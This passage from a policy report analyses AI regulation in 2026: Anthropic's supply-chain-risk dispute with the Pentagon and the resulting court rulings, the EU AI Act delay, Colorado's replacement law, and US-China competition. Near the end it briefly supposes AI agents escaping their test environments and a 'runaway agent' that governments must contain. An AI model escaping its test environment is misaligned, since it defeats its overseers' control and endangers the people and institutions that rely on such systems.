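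Amodei opposed autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He accepted that they might one day be vital for defense but said current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. His objection to surveillance was about what the law allows. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have allowed much of what Anthropic objected to.

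The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If so, the limits would hardly have constrained the military in practice, and the real dispute was over who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, saying that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that officers could call the company in real time to request an exception.

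The department has a point, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a software company, and a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to respond. But Anthropic wasn't asking to direct operations when it declined to sell its product for two purposes, and it had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Later that afternoon, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the two challenges had opposite results.

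| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Status in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force |

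In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She thought officials' conduct didn't fit their stated fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but not that it could also cut Anthropic off from companies whose other business had nothing to do with defense.

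The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It held that training a product to refuse certain tasks can "manipulate" it within the meaning of the Supply Chain Security Act, whatever the company's motive (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and on past refusals. That evidence looks weak for the military version, because the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version.

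Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

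Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

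### What each kind of rule can do

Anthropic kept its two limits even though it expected to lose the contract and had been threatened with worse. It later gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Keeping the limits is stronger evidence of a credible commitment than most of the industry's record, though Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in the same month. The limits were specific, and the other party would have noticed at once if the company had given in. The stand may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits, so it is unknown whether the company lost more than it gained.

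No American statute would have required Anthropic to refuse, and neither would the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A company can set a limit where legislators have chosen not to or haven't yet noticed a problem, and can apply it in every country where it sells. It can also build the limit into the model, though the D.C. Circuit's reading makes that riskier for a company that sells to the US government.

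But Anthropic's refusal kept only Claude out of these uses. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the department said their agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy Americans' location records, the rule would bind the agencies whichever company's model they used, and it would remain in force if a company's management changed.

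A law can also protect a company's ability to refuse certain uses of its product. Congress could amend the Supply Chain Security Act so that an openly disclosed usage limit doesn't count as manipulation. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it couldn't treat a supplier as a saboteur for disclosing such a limit in advance.

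## Whether governments will keep their own rules in force

A fine deters a company only if the company expects the government to collect it. A legislature can postpone or repeal a law, a prosecutor can decline to enforce it, and a federal government can ask the courts to strike down a state law. A government's promise to enforce its rules therefore has to be credible too, for much the same reasons as a company's promise to follow them.

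The earlier inequality can include this doubt. Let *q* be the chance that a rule is still in force, and that the state enforces it, when a breach comes out. A company driven by profit keeps its promise if

*p*(*qF* + *R*) ≥ *G*

In the earlier example of a skipped safeguard, with a one-in-five chance of exposure, a $240 million fine was enough because the company was sure it would have to pay if exposed. If the company sees only an even chance that the state will impose the fine, the fine has to be $480 million, and at one chance in ten it has to be $2.4 billion. Legislators can't keep raising the fine to make up for officials' reluctance to impose it, because officials may be more reluctant to impose a ruinous one.

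### How a government can bind itself

The classic study of this problem, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), is about royal debt. It describes two ways a ruler can make a promise believable. He can build a record of keeping his word, or he can accept constraints that stop him from breaking it. North and Weingast think a good record seldom lasts, because a ruler who may lose a war this year cares little about his credit in ten years. A company that expects the AI race to end soon has a similar reason to neglect its reputation.

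England's Stuart kings had neither a good record nor firm constraints. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and then paid no interest for several years. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% on its own authority and did not repay the loan until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. A king who ignored these limits risked losing his throne. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight France, so he had a reason to accept the bargain. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

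David Stasavage, a political scientist, finds this account compelling but incomplete. In *Credible Commitment*, he argues that giving more people a veto should, on average, make a government's promises more credible, but that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. A veto protects a promise only if someone with the veto wants the promise kept. England's Parliament included wealthy people who lost money when the king defaulted. An AI law protects a large public that mostly isn't paying attention, while the companies it restrains follow amendments closely.

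### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI it calls high-risk. This category includes systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The change took effect six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

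The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, gives the reasons for the delay in its preamble. Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, and keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than the legislators thought justified. This is a reasonable defense. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool has to guess which tests would prove that the tool complies, and without an authority, nobody checks whether the guess was right. If a law starts under those conditions, companies could learn to ignore it.

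But member states caused part of the problem by missing their own deadline for appointing authorities. If a government can postpone a rule because it hasn't prepared, it can easily avoid keeping its promise.

One postponement can also make another more likely, because it gives companies more reason to expect a second and put off preparing. Suppose that preparing in good time costs a company $10 million and a last-minute rush costs $15 million, while a company that has done nothing when the date moves pays nothing for now. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance that the date will hold is below two-thirds. If many companies wait, legislators have another reason to delay, because the industry isn't ready.

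The EU had many vetoes, but nobody used one to keep the old date. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the Parliament's vote for it on June 16, 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on June 29. This fits Stasavage's point that vetoes aren't sufficient. But the vetoes did make the retreat slow and public, which gave opponents months to object.

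The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it judged that standards and other support were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council replaced that mechanism with fixed delays. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on a further extension. A fixed date is better than an open-ended one, but the original date of August 2, 2026 was also fixed, and the EU postponed it. The EU's preparations tell companies more about whether the new dates will hold. In November 2026 the Commission was taking comments on a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights but had not yet adopted final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

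The delay may permanently exempt some systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched during the extra 16 months could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays largely the same.

The amending law also extended the Act by adding the ban on non-consensual AI-made sexual images and giving the AI Office powers to inspect and to impose periodic penalties. But it softened one duty already in force. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is true except for this duty.

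### Colorado's law before it began

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). No company ever had to obey it. Lawmakers first moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

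In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law was unconstitutional because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups and sexes while exempting some discrimination that promotes diversity. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

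Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and shielded companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The independent courts that North and Weingast describe held the government to its promises, but a court can also release companies from a government's rules.

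Less than three weeks after that order, Polis signed a replacement law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. Companies must instead tell people when they use an automated tool to influence an important decision, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

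Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, said the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law is weaker, but a regulator can check more easily whether a company sent an explanation than whether it took reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to concerns about overregulation and cites the EU's delay as one sign of them. The EU reached its deal on the delay in the same month as Colorado's new law, so the deal can hardly have been the main cause. But governments that want to weaken or delay their rules can now cite others that have done so.

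Colorado's new law may not have much effect on January 1. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date as the deadline, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on the xAI case. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's transparency duties (National Law Review, *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*), so they will go unenforced if that office holds back.

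Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this assurance "does not bind future enforcement decisions". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Failing that, he wants the restraint written into the rules. He is right that companies can't rely on a statement of intent, and critics make the same objection to safety frameworks. The public can't rely on it either, because nothing in it obliges the office to become stricter later. Weiser's term also ends in January 2027, so later enforcement will be up to a successor.

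### Washington and the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Colorado case with this order and with the administration's March 2026 plan for federal legislation.

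The administration's main argument is that a company operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow as many as fifty different sets of rules. The frontier laws differ, for example, in how soon a developer must report an incident. But a developer can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline, so in this case the differences make compliance more expensive but not impossible.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Zhang and colleagues explain that preempting these laws, or overriding them with federal law, generally takes an act of Congress, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By the November 2026 elections, Congress had still not preempted the frontier laws.

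The states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois went further the following July by requiring audits. Republican-led Georgia and Nebraska have passed laws on chatbot safety. The threat of lawsuits evidently didn't stop these states, though it is harder to tell whether it made their laws milder.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Federal AI safety bills were already pending, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a government testing program before release. Any bill that the outgoing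 Congress doesn't pass lapses when its term ends in January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Trump can also veto a new bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber.

A federal statute would last longer than an executive order, which the next president can withdraw in a day, but it wouldn't necessarily be stricter than the state laws it replaced. If Congress preempted those laws and replaced them with only a duty to publish a framework, developers would no longer face Illinois's audits.

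### Pressure on Brussels and Britain's missing bill

The EU has to enforce its rules mostly against American companies, and the American government has objected to its digital laws for years. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. That December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Weeks later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. A fine under the AI Act could be many times larger, and officials have to expect a correspondingly stronger reaction.

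The standards were late, which is enough to explain the 2026 postponement, and the public record doesn't show that this pressure caused it. The EU also left in place the duties that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those on general-purpose models. The first large fine will be a harder test of whether the EU keeps its rules in force. By late November the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but had announced no penalty under the Act against either.

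Several advocacy groups doubt that questions will be enough. In an open letter described by Uuk, they urged EU leaders to be ready to move to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results. The amending law's preamble calls for adequate staff and money for the AI Office, but a preamble doesn't oblige anyone to provide them.

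Britain has no such law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By September 2026, after two years in office, Labour had only hinted at a bill and had published no consultation, according to Mondaq. That month a parliamentary committee on human rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It asked for an AI statute, an independent oversight body and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute.

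There are reasons to wait. A statute drafted in 2024 might have barely addressed swarms of agents, and any eventual bill may, according to Mondaq, cover more than frontier safety and so take longer to prepare. In the meantime, the institute can test only what developers choose to submit, as it found with Mythos 5.1. A government's promise to legislate is much like a company's voluntary commitment, because either can be delayed without paying a fine. Voters can punish a government for the delay, but they also have many other issues to consider.

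### Which rules have lasted

| Rule | Whom it binds | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Makers and users of such systems in many industries | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| EU, high-risk AI in products | Makers of products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Colorado | Developers and users of automated decision tools | February 2026 | January 1, 2027, in a narrower form |
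| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of these models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | Unchanged |

The delayed rules apply to companies across the economy, many of which use AI without developing it. These companies had a lot to lose from unclear duties, and they have representatives in every legislature. The rules that took effect on time apply to far fewer companies, whose products had alarmed the public.

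SB 53 could also begin without official technical standards, because each developer writes its own framework. In the EU, experts finished the Code of Practice only weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began, but legislators didn't move the date. A state that relies on companies' own rules can start enforcing sooner and has one less excuse for delay, an advantage of enforced self-regulation that its critics tend to overlook. Five cases are too few to prove the pattern, however. New York weakened the RAISE Act before it began, so governments can retreat from narrow laws too.

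### Rivals abroad

Even a state that is certain to enforce its law can reassure companies only about competitors in its jurisdiction. In the race model, fining only one of the two companies left that company far behind, and a domestic fine has the same effect when the rival is foreign. The fine can stop two domestic companies from racing each other, but it doesn't change what a foreign company could gain by racing.

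Governments then face the same dilemma. A government that cares only about its own company's payoff can raise that payoff by repealing the fine. If both governments reason this way, neither regulates, and both companies end up worse off than if they had both taken precautions. Foreign competition is therefore also a reason to doubt that a domestic law will last. According to Mondaq, Trump's AI policy focuses on beating China.

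This argument leaves out the people a disaster would harm. A government that cares about harm to its own citizens may want to prevent accidents at domestic companies regardless of what foreign developers do. For example, an American rule that keeps AI agents from escaping their test environments protects American hospitals from those agents even if no Chinese laboratory follows it.

China's record gives foreign rivals only partial reassurance. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework, although five other signatories have not either. In a survey they cite, three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

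The Chinese state has more control over the release of AI models than California does. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessments deal mainly with content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A draft standard in 2024 mentioned models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but adding tests for catastrophic risks to the assessments is still only a proposal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators register a model only if it passes such tests and its developer has a safety framework. This rule would hold Chinese companies to the same requirements as one another, but an American company would still have to take the results on trust.

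Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A warning from one government could help the other contain a runaway agent. But the channel doesn't let either government inspect the other's laboratories, so neither can use it to confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises.

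Tying rules to access to a large market can spread them further than talks do. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that sells in the EU faces the same fines as a French one.

The race model gives a rough idea of how large a market must be for the threat of losing it to stop the foreign company from skipping precautions. Against a careful rival, the company expects 76.2 points if it skips them and 51 if it takes them. If skipping them would certainly shut it out of the market, that market has to supply about 33% of its winnings. If the authority catches only half of such companies, the share rises to about 66%. A market that supplied a quarter of the winnings, as in the earlier EU example, would be too small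 on its own, but several governments acting together might reach the threshold. Uuk's newsletter reports that the EU is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of European rules through trade the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a company can't cheaply make a separate product for Europe. Developers train a frontier model once and sell it everywhere, so a European rule about training could protect people in other countries too. A rule requiring a filter that blocks dangerous requests might not, because a developer can switch the filter on for European users alone.

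Companies can also withhold their models from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would do this with some of its models, citing uncertainty about the rules. A developer that works mainly for its own government, or gives its model weights away, has little European revenue to lose.
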